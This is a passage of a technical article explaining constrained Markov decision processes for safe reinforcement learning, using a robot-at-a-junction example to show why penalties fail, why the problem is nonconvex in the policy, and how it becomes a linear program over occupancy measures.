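# Safe reinforcement learning as a constrained Markov decision process: nonconvexity and global optimality

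## The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm those actions may cause. For example, a delivery robot should be fast but should rarely hit anything. Researchers usually formulate such a problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping each of one or more expected total costs within a set limit.

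The CMDP is nonconvex when written in terms of the agent's behaviour, so an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is better than all those near it but far from the best overall. If the model is finite and the agent may randomise freely, however, the same problem can be written as a linear program in different variables, and linear programs can be solved exactly and efficiently. Whether an algorithm can compute the best safe behaviour therefore depends not on nonconvexity alone but on the model, the behaviours the algorithm can represent, and the exact definition of "safe".

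### States, actions, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts in discrete steps. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The process then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution $\rho$.

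A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. If every episode (one run of the process from start to end) finishes after a few steps, discounting is unnecessary and $\gamma$ can equal 1.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action. In general it may use the whole history of the episode. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, so that one can write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, and deterministic if it never randomises. The value of a policy is the expected total reward that it collects from the starting distribution:

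$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 \sim \rho,\ a_t \sim \pi.$$

The expectation averages over the random start, the random moves of the process and the policy's own randomness.

The goal in an ordinary MDP is to find the policy with the highest value. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) recalls that a single deterministic policy, depending only on the current state, is optimal for every starting distribution. With constraints, the optimal policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting distribution.

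### Costs and limits

A CMDP adds $m$ cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ to the MDP, and a limit $b_i$ for each. Every cost has a value, defined just like the value of the reward with $c_i$ in place of $r$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\ V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

A policy that satisfies all $m$ inequalities is feasible. With $m = 0$ the ordinary MDP returns.

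The maximum is over all policies, including those with memory, but memory isn't needed here either. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites the classical result that stationary policies can match the expected totals of any history-dependent policy. This result covers constraints on the expected value of a sum, and the paper shows that it fails when the limit must hold in every episode.

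Some papers reverse the inequality. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, require the value of a utility $g$ to be at least $b$. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, do the same with several "constraint rewards"; one of their motivating cases is a wireless network controller that maximises throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. Setting $c = -g$ and reversing the sign of the limit converts one form into the other, so the choice does not affect the problem's difficulty, but it changes the sign of every constraint term in the formulas.

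The constrained Markov decision process comes from operations research and is older than safe reinforcement learning. In *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962), Cyrus Derman studied problems in which an operator observes a system's state and chooses a decision, with finitely many states and decisions, and showed that linear programming yields optimal rules for them. Ten years later, in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, Derman and Arthur Veinott minimised a long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often the process takes each action in each state. Earlier work had solved this problem only when every deterministic stationary policy has at most one ergodic class, a set of states that the process never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. Derman and Veinott removed that restriction. Altman (1999) wrote the standard book on the subject, in which a typical controller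 has several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput, and optimises one of them under inequality constraints on the rest.

Safe reinforcement learning took over this model nearly unchanged, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls it the prevalent formalism of the field in recent years. The setting in which people try to solve it has changed, though. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a substantial older literature on tabular and linear models with the newer attempt to train neural networks on high-dimensional, continuous problems. The model is appealing partly because it is convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that the cost value has the same structure as the reward value: with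 a common discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values. An algorithm that can estimate and improve the reward value can therefore handle the cost value too.

### A robot at a junction

In a small example, a robot stands at a junction. With probability $x$ it enters a corridor; otherwise it takes a detour, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the corridor it runs with probability $y$, which earns 4 and incurs a collision cost of 1. Otherwise it walks, which earns 3 and incurs a delay cost of 1. Either way the episode ends. There is no discounting, and the limit on each expected cost is $1/4$.

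The model has two states in which the robot chooses, the junction and the corridor, and the pair $(x,y)$ describes every stationary policy. An episode can go in only three ways:

| Course of the episode | Probability | Reward | Collision cost | Delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | $1-x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, running | $xy$ | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor, walking | $x(1-y)$ | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding gives

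$$V_r = (1-x) + 4xy + 3x(1-y) = 1 + 2x + xy.$$

The expected collision cost is $xy$ and the expected delay cost is $x(1-y)$, so the CMDP reads

$$\max_{0 \le x,y \le 1}\ 1 + 2x + xy \quad \text{subject to} \quad xy \le \tfrac14, \quad x(1-y) \le \tfrac14.$$

Adding the two constraints gives $x \le 1/2$, so the robot may enter the corridor in at most half of its episodes, no matter how it behaves there.

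The best policy is $x = y = 1/2$. Running earns 3 more than the detour and walking earns 2 more, so the value can also be written as $1 + 3 \cdot xy + 2 \cdot x(1-y)$. Under the limits this is at most $1 + 3/4 + 2/4 = 9/4$. A policy must reach both limits to attain this value, and only $x = y = 1/2$ does.

Restricting the agent to deterministic policies lowers the optimal value by $5/4$, to 1. Always running has a collision cost of 1 and always walking has a delay cost of 1, so both violate the constraints. The only feasible deterministic behaviour is to take the detour every time.

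Whether a feasible policy exists also depends on where episodes start. If every episode began inside the same corridor, the two expected costs would be $y$ and $1-y$. These sum to 1, so no policy could keep both at $1/4$ or less.

### What an expected-cost limit promises

Under $x = y = 1/2$ both limits hold exactly, but one episode in four has a collision cost of 1, four times the limit, and the rest have a cost of 0. On average, the robot collides about 250 times in 1,000 episodes, and its chance of getting through ten episodes in a row without a collision is under 6 per cent. This still satisfies the constraint, which limits only the average cost over episodes. Capping the cost of each episode, or providing a guarantee after every possible history, is a different and often harder problem.

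In the junction example, the expected collision cost equals the probability of a collision, because a collision costs 1 and can happen only once per episode. To limit the chance of failure, Kushwaha and colleagues recommend assigning a cost of 1 on entry to a failure state and 0 otherwise. They add that the expected cost is then "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. The discount can make a large difference. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost. If all failures happen at step 100, a limit of 0.1 on the expected discounted cost allows a true failure probability of about 0.27.

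Expected cost and the probability of being unsafe differ further when costs can recur within an episode. Suppose a policy stays out of the unsafe region in 95 episodes out of 100 and spends ten steps there in each of the other five. Its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5, while its probability of ever being unsafe in an episode is 0.05. Without discounting, the probability can never exceed the expected count, so Wachi and colleagues replace a limit on the probability with a more cautious limit on the expectation. Any policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one, but the new limit can rule out good policies. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply the probabilistic guarantee, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

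An expected cost also does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. A cost of 1 in every fourth episode and a cost of 25 in every hundredth both average $1/4$ per episode. If the second is worse, the cost function has to reflect that, for instance by making cost grow more than proportionally with the severity of the damage.

Many algorithms have guarantees only for a mixture policy, which draws one policy at random from a stored set at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. Lu and colleagues object that such a mixture satisfies the constraints only on average over the draw, while a single policy in the set may violate them badly. At the junction, a mixture that draws "always detour" with probability $1/2$ and "always run" and "always walk" with probability $1/4$ each has the same expected costs as the policy $x = y = 1/2$. If the mixture is redrawn every episode,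 an observer cannot tell the two apart. If an operator draws once and installs the result permanently, then with probability $1/4$ the installed policy makes the robot collide in every episode.

### Why a fixed penalty is not the same thing

It may seem simpler to do without constraints: subtract some multiple of the costs from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP. At the junction, a common penalty weight $w$ on both costs turns the objective into

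$$1 + 2x + xy - w\,x,$$

since the two expected costs add up to $x$. For any $w$ below 3 the best choice is $x = y = 1$, which means a collision in every episode. For any $w$ above 3 it is $x = 0$, the permanent detour. At exactly 3 the detour and running tie, walking is strictly worse, and the best feasible policy among the tied ones has $x = 1/4$, $y = 1$ and a value of $7/4$. No common weight leads to $9/4$.

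Giving collision and delay separate weights still cannot single out $x = y = 1/2$ as the best policy. The weights can make all three courses of action equally good, but then every policy has the same penalised value, so maximising it gives no reason to prefer $x = y = 1/2$. (Such weights are useful later, as the multipliers of the constrained problem.) Any penalised MDP is still an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is among its best, and at the junction the only safe deterministic policy is the detour. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states more generally that a stationary reward function cannot express a wide class of goals that includes constrained MDPs.

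Experiments with neural networks show a similar jump. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) compared its method, which handles the constraint directly, with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. On Ant-Circle, a task for a simulated four-legged robot, a coefficient of 1 produced policies that earned high reward at very high cost, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that kept cost low but never learned to earn any reward. The kind of tie that occurs at the junction probably doesn't explain all of this, because the course of training also matters. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) suggests that a large penalty outweighs the little reward the agent earns early in training, so learning can settle on a poor policy that merely avoids cost. The same paper found that tasks with higher attainable reward needed larger coefficients, so a weight tuned on one task does not carry over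 to another.

*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, explains the failure more abstractly. If the curve of the best attainable objective against the constraint level has a dent, no fixed weighted sum reaches the points inside it, and finding out whether there is a dent at the relevant level requires solving the constrained problem first. The junction has no dent, but a fixed weight still fails there. Its best value is $1 + 3b_1 + 2b_2$ as long as the limits $b_1$ on collision and $b_2$ on delay sum to at most 1, and this linearity is enough to cause the failure.

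A penalty can also apply only to the excess over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties of this type, such as the square of the excess, generally match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity. At the junction, with a coefficient of 100 on each squared excess, the best policy has an expected collision cost of 0.265 and an expected delay cost of 0.26. A larger coefficient reduces the excess but never eliminates it. Under extra conditions, certain penalties with a kink at the limit can be exact at a finite coefficient, but the coefficient needed still depends on the problem.

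### Limits on the final policy and limits on the learner

Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as high performance with the constraints satisfied "during training and deployment". The CMDP meets only part of this goal, because its constraints apply to the policy that solves the problem and not to the policies a learner tries before finding it. This does no harm if the designer knows the model and computes the solution offline. But a learner that does not know the rewards, costs and transitions has to discover them by acting, and its mistakes have real consequences unless it practises in a simulator.

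Castellano and colleagues criticise the common methods because they typically guarantee feasibility only in the limit and may violate the constraints an unbounded number of times during training. For example, a junction robot that collides in each of its first 1,000 episodes, at $x = y = 1$, still solves the CMDP exactly if it then settles at $x = y = 1/2$.

Published guarantees on "constraint violation" need careful reading for the same reason. Ding and colleagues average the shortfall over all the policies the algorithm passes through, and count a violation only if the average is on the wrong side of the limit. A policy well within the limit can therefore offset one that exceeds it. If the robot uses "always run" in one of every four training rounds and "always detour" in the other three, its average collision cost is $1/4$ and its measured violation is zero, even though a quarter of the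 policies have a collision cost four times the limit.

Staying within the limits throughout training requires prior knowledge. Suppose the robot's designer knows that the detour incurs neither cost and that no episode can incur more than 1 of either. Then any policy with $x \le 1/4$ is feasible whatever the robot does in the corridor, so it can try both running and walking there. Once it has measured both, it can hold $y$ at $1/2$ and raise $x$ step by step to $1/2$ while keeping both expected costs at or below the limit. Without those two facts, the robot could not have known that its first trip into the corridor was allowed. Even with them, it will have collisions while it learns, because the limit applies only to expected costs. Some researchers therefore want stricter constraints for uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023)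 treats problems in which the constraints must hold with probability one, even during training.

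## Why the problem is not convex in the policy

In the junction example, a few lines of algebra were enough to find the best policy. A realistic model may have thousands of action probabilities to choose. The usual approach is to start from some policy and improve it step by step until no small change helps. Whether the resulting policy is the best overall depends first on whether the problem is convex.

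### What convexity would guarantee

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex and a crescent is not. A function $f$ is concave if

$$f(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) \ \ge\ \lambda f(u) + (1-\lambda) f(v)$$

for all points $u$ and $v$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points. If the inequality always runs the other way, $f$ is convex, and a linear function is both. A convex program maximises a concave function over a convex set. One pair of points with a bad midpoint ($\lambda = 1/2$) is enough to refute either property.

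In a convex program, every local optimum is a global optimum. If some feasible point were better than a local optimum, the segment between them would also be feasible, and the objective along it would lie on or above the straight line rising from the lower value to the higher one. Points arbitrarily close to the local optimum would then be better than it, which contradicts local optimality.

In a convex problem, the tangent plane to the concave objective at the current point lies on or above the objective everywhere, so it gives an upper bound on the optimum. The average of several feasible points is also feasible, and its objective value is at least the average of theirs. Many convex optimisation methods therefore return the average of all the points they have visited.

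The set of stationary policies is convex. Averaging two policies entry by entry gives entries that are nonnegative and sum to 1 in each state, so the average is also a stationary policy. At the junction, the policies fill the square $0 \le x, y \le 1$. Any nonconvexity in the problem must therefore come from the values.

### Values multiply action probabilities

The robot collides only if it enters the corridor and then runs. It makes these choices in different states, with separate probabilities, so the chance of a collision is the product $xy$. In general, the probability that an episode begins with the states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t$ is

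$$\rho(s_0)\,\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\cdots P(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The terms $\rho$ and $P$ are constants of the model, while each action in the trajectory contributes one factor that the agent controls. A value is a sum of rewards or costs weighted by trajectory probabilities. If every episode ends within $H$ steps, the value is a polynomial of degree at most $H$ in the entries of the policy.

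A product is linear in each factor alone but not in both together. The reward and both costs therefore change along straight lines if the robot changes only $x$ or only $y$, but generally along curves if it changes both at once.

The curvature disappears when the policy does not affect which states the robot visits. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot into the corridor in half of all episodes, so that the robot chooses only $y$. Its value is then $2 + y/2$, its collision cost is $y/2$ and its delay cost is $(1-y)/2$. All three are linear in $y$, so the problem is a convex program.

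When a process can return to a state it has already visited, episodes may have no maximum length, and the products form an infinite series. Discounting makes the series converge, and its sum is a ratio of polynomials. Suppose the robot patrols a circuit instead, earns 1 per lap, and after each lap continues with probability $q$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ its value satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9\,qV$, so

$$V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9\,q}.$$

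This is 1 at $q = 0$ and 10 at $q = 1$, but about 1.82 at $q = 1/2$, far below the endpoints' average of 5.5. In a model with loops, even a single decision can destroy concavity.

The same calculation works for any finite model. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $r_\pi$ the vector of expected rewards per step in each state. Then

$$V_r(\pi) = \rho^{\top}(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi .$$

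*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) applies Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of a linear system as a ratio of determinants. Both determinants are polynomials in the policy's entries, and their ratio has degree at most the number of states.

They also prove a sharper bound, that the degree is at most $k$ along the segment between two policies that differ in $k$ states. If the policies differ in only one state, the value at a fraction $\lambda$ of the way is $V_0 + c(\lambda)(V_1 - V_0)$, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the values at the two ends and $c$ rises from 0 to 1. For the patrol, $c(\lambda) = 0.1\lambda/(1 - 0.9\lambda)$. Changing the policy in one state can therefore make the value nonlinear in $\lambda$ but cannot make it rise and then fall, which requires simultaneous changes in at least two states,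 as at the junction.

### Without any constraint

To test whether the problem is nonconvex because several cost limits push the policy in different directions, we can remove both limits in the junction example and then restore them one at a time.

With no cost limits, the problem is to maximise $V_r = 1 + 2x + xy$ over the square. The value is 1 at $(0,0)$ and 4 at $(1,1)$. At the midpoint $(1/2, 1/2)$ it is 2.25, below the average of 2.5. The objective is therefore not concave, so even this problem is not a convex program.

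The quarter is missing because the midpoint policy sometimes walks in the corridor, which neither original policy ever does. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode and then follows either $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ throughout, it takes the detour half the time and runs through the corridor half the time, which earns 2.5 on average. The midpoint policy also enters the corridor half the time, but once inside it runs in only half of the cases and walks in the rest. The policy $(0,0)$ would walk in the corridor but never goes there, so that choice has no effect until we average the policy with one that does go there.

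The tangent plane also fails as an upper bound. At $(0,0)$ it is $1 + 2x$, which is at most 3 on the square, but the true maximum is 4. The surface bends the opposite way from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, where the value $1 + 3t - t^2$ is concave in $t$. The surface is a saddle, so $V_r$ is neither concave nor convex.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove the result for ordinary, unconstrained MDPs in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, a paper on methods that improve a policy by following the slope of its value. Their example is deterministic, and the agent's choice matters in only two states. The agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly in both, so the value is again a product of two probabilities.

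Restricting the agent to adjusting the weights on a fixed set of controllers does not restore concavity in general. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an MDP with five states and two controllers in which the value is not a concave function of the weights. The junction example suggests how this can happen. Let one controller be $(0,0)$ and the other $(1,1)$, with weight $t$ on $(1,1)$. If the robot redraws its controller at every step, it follows the policy $(t,t)$ and earns $1 + 2t + t^2$, which is not concave in $t$. If it draws one controller per episode, it earns $1 + 3t$, which is linear.

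### With one constraint

With the collision limit $xy \le 1/4$ restored as the only constraint, the policies $(1, 1/4)$ and $(1/4, 1)$ both meet it exactly. The first always enters the corridor and runs there with probability $1/4$, while the second enters with probability $1/4$ and always runs. Their midpoint, $(5/8, 5/8)$, has a collision cost of $25/64$, or about 0.39, which exceeds the limit. This single constraint therefore makes the feasible set nonconvex. The set is the part of the square under the curve $y = 1/(4x)$, which bends inwards.

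This matters for any method that returns an average of the policies it has visited. If a learner alternates between these two policies and then returns their entry-by-entry average, the robot collides in 39 per cent of episodes, compared with 25 per cent under either policy alone. A mixture of the two policies keeps the rate at 25 per cent, which is one reason so many guarantees are for mixtures.

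A curved cost function does not always produce a nonconvex feasible set, though. Suppose an operator wanted the robot to run at least a quarter of the time, making the constraint $xy \ge 1/4$. The feasible set would then be the part of the square on or above the same curve. This region is convex, even though $xy$ is not a concave function. A constraint on the first decision alone, such as $x \le 1/2$, also gives a convex set, because it is linear. The objective and the constraint set therefore need separate proofs.

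Researchers do not usually attribute the nonconvexity to the number of constraints. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) pose the problem with one constraint, describe both the objective and that constraint as nonconvex in the policy parameters, and call the extension to several constraints straightforward. Ding and colleagues also use a single constraint for convenience and note that their convergence guarantees extend to several.

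### With several constraints

Restoring the delay limit $x(1-y) \le 1/4$ shrinks the feasible set but does not make it convex. The policy $(1/4, 1)$ has a collision cost of $1/4$ and no delay cost, and the policy $(1/2, 1/2)$ has a cost of $1/4$ for each. Both are feasible, but their midpoint $(3/8, 3/4)$ has a collision cost of $9/32$, which exceeds the limit.

Every $y$ is feasible when $x \le 1/4$. For larger $x$, $y$ must lie between $1 - 1/(4x)$ and $1/(4x)$. This range shrinks as $x$ grows, until only the point $(1/2, 1/2)$ is left, which is the optimal policy. The sides of the feasible set curve inwards as they approach this point.

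Adding a constraint can even make a nonconvex feasible set convex. Suppose the operator at the junction also limits how often the robot enters the corridor, with a cost of 1 per entry and a limit of $1/4$. Then $x \le 1/4$, and the collision and delay limits hold automatically. The feasible set, which was nonconvex with one or two constraints, is now a rectangle and therefore convex. The best value falls from $9/4$ to $7/4$, and the objective is still nonconcave.

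With several constraints, the feasible set is an intersection of regions whose boundaries may all curve, so its shape is harder to describe and correcting one violation may cause another. From $(1/2, 1/2)$, for example, running less often in the corridor lowers the collision cost but raises the delay cost above its limit.

The limits can also contradict each other, as the collision and delay limits do when every episode starts inside the corridor. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) observe in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the values in such problems typically conflict, so a policy that is good for one is poor for another. In their monitoring example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a third location between them. An agent that chooses with equal probability between the two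 moves available in each place meets both requirements and is optimal. If both requirements were raised to 60 per cent, the agent could meet either one but not both, because together they would take 120 per cent of its time.

Methods based on multipliers, the nonnegative weights attached to the constraints, also have more to find when there are more constraints. A problem with $m$ constraints needs $m$ weights, which must be chosen together because changing one alters the policy and with it all the other costs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that good weights depend on the transition probabilities, which a learner usually does not know.

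### Softmax parameters

So far the unknowns have been the action probabilities themselves, an arrangement known as direct parametrisation. Learning algorithms often use softmax parametrisation instead. It assigns a real number $\theta_{s,a}$ to every action in every state and sets

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta_{s,a'}}}.$$

Any real values of $\theta$ give valid probabilities, so an algorithm can update $\theta$ without correcting the result. Every action has positive probability, so the policy can only approach a deterministic one, as some parameters grow without bound relative to others.

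A problem can be convex in one set of variables and not in another, so the midpoint tests at the junction do not settle the matter for softmax parameters. Ding and colleagues provide a proof for them. Their example extends the MDP of Agarwal and colleagues with a utility that must stay above a threshold. In the first state the agent can go up, which earns a utility of 1 and ends the episode, or go right to a second state. There, going up earns a reward of 1 and a utility of 1, and going right earns nothing. If $p_1$ is the probability of going right in the first state and $p_2$ that of going up in the second, then

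$$V_r = p_1 p_2, \qquad V_g = (1-p_1) + p_1 p_2 = 1 - p_1(1-p_2).$$

They compare two policies that depend on a positive number $z$. In the first policy, the action "right" in the first state and the action "up" in the second each have parameter $\log z$, and the other actions have parameter 0, so $p_1 = p_2 = z/(1+z)$. The second policy uses $-\log z$ instead of $\log z$, so $p_1 = p_2 = 1/(1+z)$. At the midpoint between the two policies, all parameters are 0 and the agent chooses each action with probability $1/2$.

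| | First policy | Second policy | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward value at $z = 3$ | 9/16 | 1/16 | 4/16 |
| Utility value at $z = 10$ | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.75 |

At $z = 3$ the average of the two reward values is $5/16$, above the $4/16$ at the midpoint, so the objective is not concave. At $z = 10$ both policies satisfy a requirement that the utility be at least 0.9, but their midpoint does not, so the feasible set is not convex. Both results also hold under direct parametrisation, with the same numbers, because averaging the two policies' probabilities also gives $1/2$ everywhere.

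This example is nonconvex for the same reason as the junction. The utility is $1 - p_1(1-p_2)$, where $p_1(1-p_2)$ is the probability of two unlucky choices in a row, so a lower limit on the utility is an upper limit on that product, as in $xy \le 1/4$. The formulas in the proof omit the discount factor, although the paper's general setting is discounted. Including it with $\gamma = 0.99$ changes the three utilities to 0.909, 0.917 and 0.7475, and the conclusion still holds.

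Softmax also adds curvature, so averaging the parameters of two very cautious policies can produce a reckless one. Suppose a robot chooses once between running, walking and waiting, after which the episode ends. Everything here is linear in the action probabilities. With the parameters $(0, 4, -10)$ for the three actions, the robot almost always walks, and with $(0, -10, 4)$ it almost always waits. Under each policy it runs in fewer than 2 per cent of episodes. The average of their parameters is $(0, -3, -3)$, with which the robot runs in about 91 per cent of episodes.

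Convexity therefore depends on the numbers used to describe the robot's possible behaviours, not on the behaviours themselves. For a finite CMDP, another description makes the whole problem linear.

### Nonconvex does not mean hard

Authors sometimes infer that a problem is hard because it is nonconvex, without giving an argument. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) states that the value function is generally nonconvex in the policy parameters, "meaning that" finding a global optimum is NP-hard outside several special settings. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

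That step does not follow, because NP-hardness is a property of a whole class of problems. The usual proof is a reduction, which turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. Two policies with a bad midpoint do not provide a reduction. The worry is understandable, since maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, and the junction's objective is a quadratic function on a square. But the values of a CMDP are not arbitrary quadratics or polynomials. They depend on how probability moves from state to state, which gives them structure that a general nonconvex problem lacks. Without its limits, the junction problem is trivial because $V_r$ never falls when $x$ or $y$ rises, so the best policy is $(1,1)$.

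Müller and Montúfar recall that the objective of an unconstrained MDP is nonconvex even when the agent can set every action probability in every state, but that under mild conditions every policy at which the slope gives no direction of improvement is a global maximum. They contrast this with partially observable problems, in which the agent sees only a signal that several states may share. If the agent has no memory, so that its action can depend only on the current signal, finding its best policy is NP-hard in general. In both cases the value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy and the problem is nonconvex, so nonconvexity cannot explain why one is easy and the other hard.

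What nonconvexity does take away is the automatic guarantee, and an algorithm's designer then has to settle for a weaker one or find another argument. Yu and colleagues replace the objective and the constraint at each step with convex quadratic functions that match their estimated values and slopes at the current policy. Their proof establishes convergence only to a stationary point, where the slopes indicate no feasible improvement but a better policy may exist elsewhere. They also warn that the replacement problem may have no solution even if the original does. This can happen at the junction with only the collision limit in force. At $(1,1)$, with a coefficient of 1 on the quadratic term, the replacement for $xy$ is

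$$1 + (x-1) + (y-1) + (x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2,$$

which is never less than $1/2$. No policy appears to meet the limit of $1/4$, although the permanent detour has no collisions at all. In such cases their method looks for the point that exceeds the limit least, here $(1/2, 1/2)$, whose true collision cost happens to be exactly $1/4$.

Ding and colleagues also have a nonconcave objective and a nonconvex feasible set. For finite models with a separate softmax parameter for every action in every state, they nevertheless prove that the reward value and constraint violation, averaged over the iterations, approach those of a global optimum. The same paper contains the midpoint example that rules out convexity, and the example and the convergence result apply to the same class of problems.

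## The same problem as a linear program

The collision cost at the junction is the product $xy$ because a policy specifies what the robot does once it reaches a state, not how often it gets there. We can instead use frequencies as the unknowns: how often the robot runs in the corridor, walks there, or takes the detour. The collision limit then restricts a single unknown, and no products remain.

### Counting visits

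The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state:

$$d(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The entries of $d$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Some papers, including *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), multiply every entry by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1. Without discounting, $d(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

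The value of a policy adds up rewards step by step. Grouping the same rewards by state and action gives

$$V_r = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a), \qquad V_{c_i} = \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The rewards and costs are constants of the model, so every value is linear in $d$. This requires a common discount factor, because a cost discounted at a different rate would need its own occupancy measure.

### What enters a state must leave it

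Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The robot cannot run in the corridor more often than it enters, for example. To find the exact restriction, take a state $s'$ and add up $d(s',a')$ over its actions. The sum is the discounted number of visits to $s'$, or $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s')$. Its first term is the starting probability $\rho(s')$. For later visits, the agent must have been in some state $s$ one step earlier and taken some action $a$ that led to $s'$, so

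$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Multiplying by $\gamma^{t+1}$ and summing over $t$ gives the flow equations, one for each state:

$$\sum_{a'} d(s',a') = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, interpret $d(s,a)$ as the flow that leaves state $s$ by action $a$. The flow out of a state equals the flow that starts there plus the flow that arrives, and discounting removes a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the flow on every move.

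The CMDP is now a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{d}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a'} d(s',a') = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \\
& \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,d(s,a) \le b_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m, \\
& d(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s, a.
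\end{aligned}$$

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the linear program has $|S||A|$ nonnegative variables, $|S|$ flow equations and $m$ cost limits. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 2 costs, it has 5,000 variables, 1,000 equations and 2 limits. If episodes last exactly $H$ steps and the policy may depend on the step, each step needs its own set of variables, as in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), so the program is about $H$ times as large.

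Khachiyan in 1979 and Karmarkar in 1984 published algorithms that solve any linear program with rational coefficients in time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and the number of bits in the coefficients. Littman and colleagues conclude that an ordinary MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and the number of bits. The cost limits add only $m$ constraints, so the same conclusion holds for a CMDP. In practice many people use the older simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. It is usually fast, although some versions take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems.

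### From policies to occupancies and back

Solving this program solves the CMDP only if its feasible points correspond to real policies. The derivation of the flow equations proves one direction, that every policy has an occupancy measure satisfying them. This includes policies with memory, because the derivation assumes only that the next state depends on the current state and action.

For the other direction, take any nonnegative $d$ that satisfies the flow equations. Let $D(s) = \sum_a d(s,a)$ be the total for state $s$, and define a stationary policy by

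$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')} \quad \text{wherever } D(s) > 0.$$

In the remaining states the policy may choose in any way. It remains to show that the occupancy measure of $\pi$ is $d$ itself. By construction $d(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\,D(s)$ in every state, and substituting this into the flow equations gives

$$D(s') = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_s P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,D(s),$$

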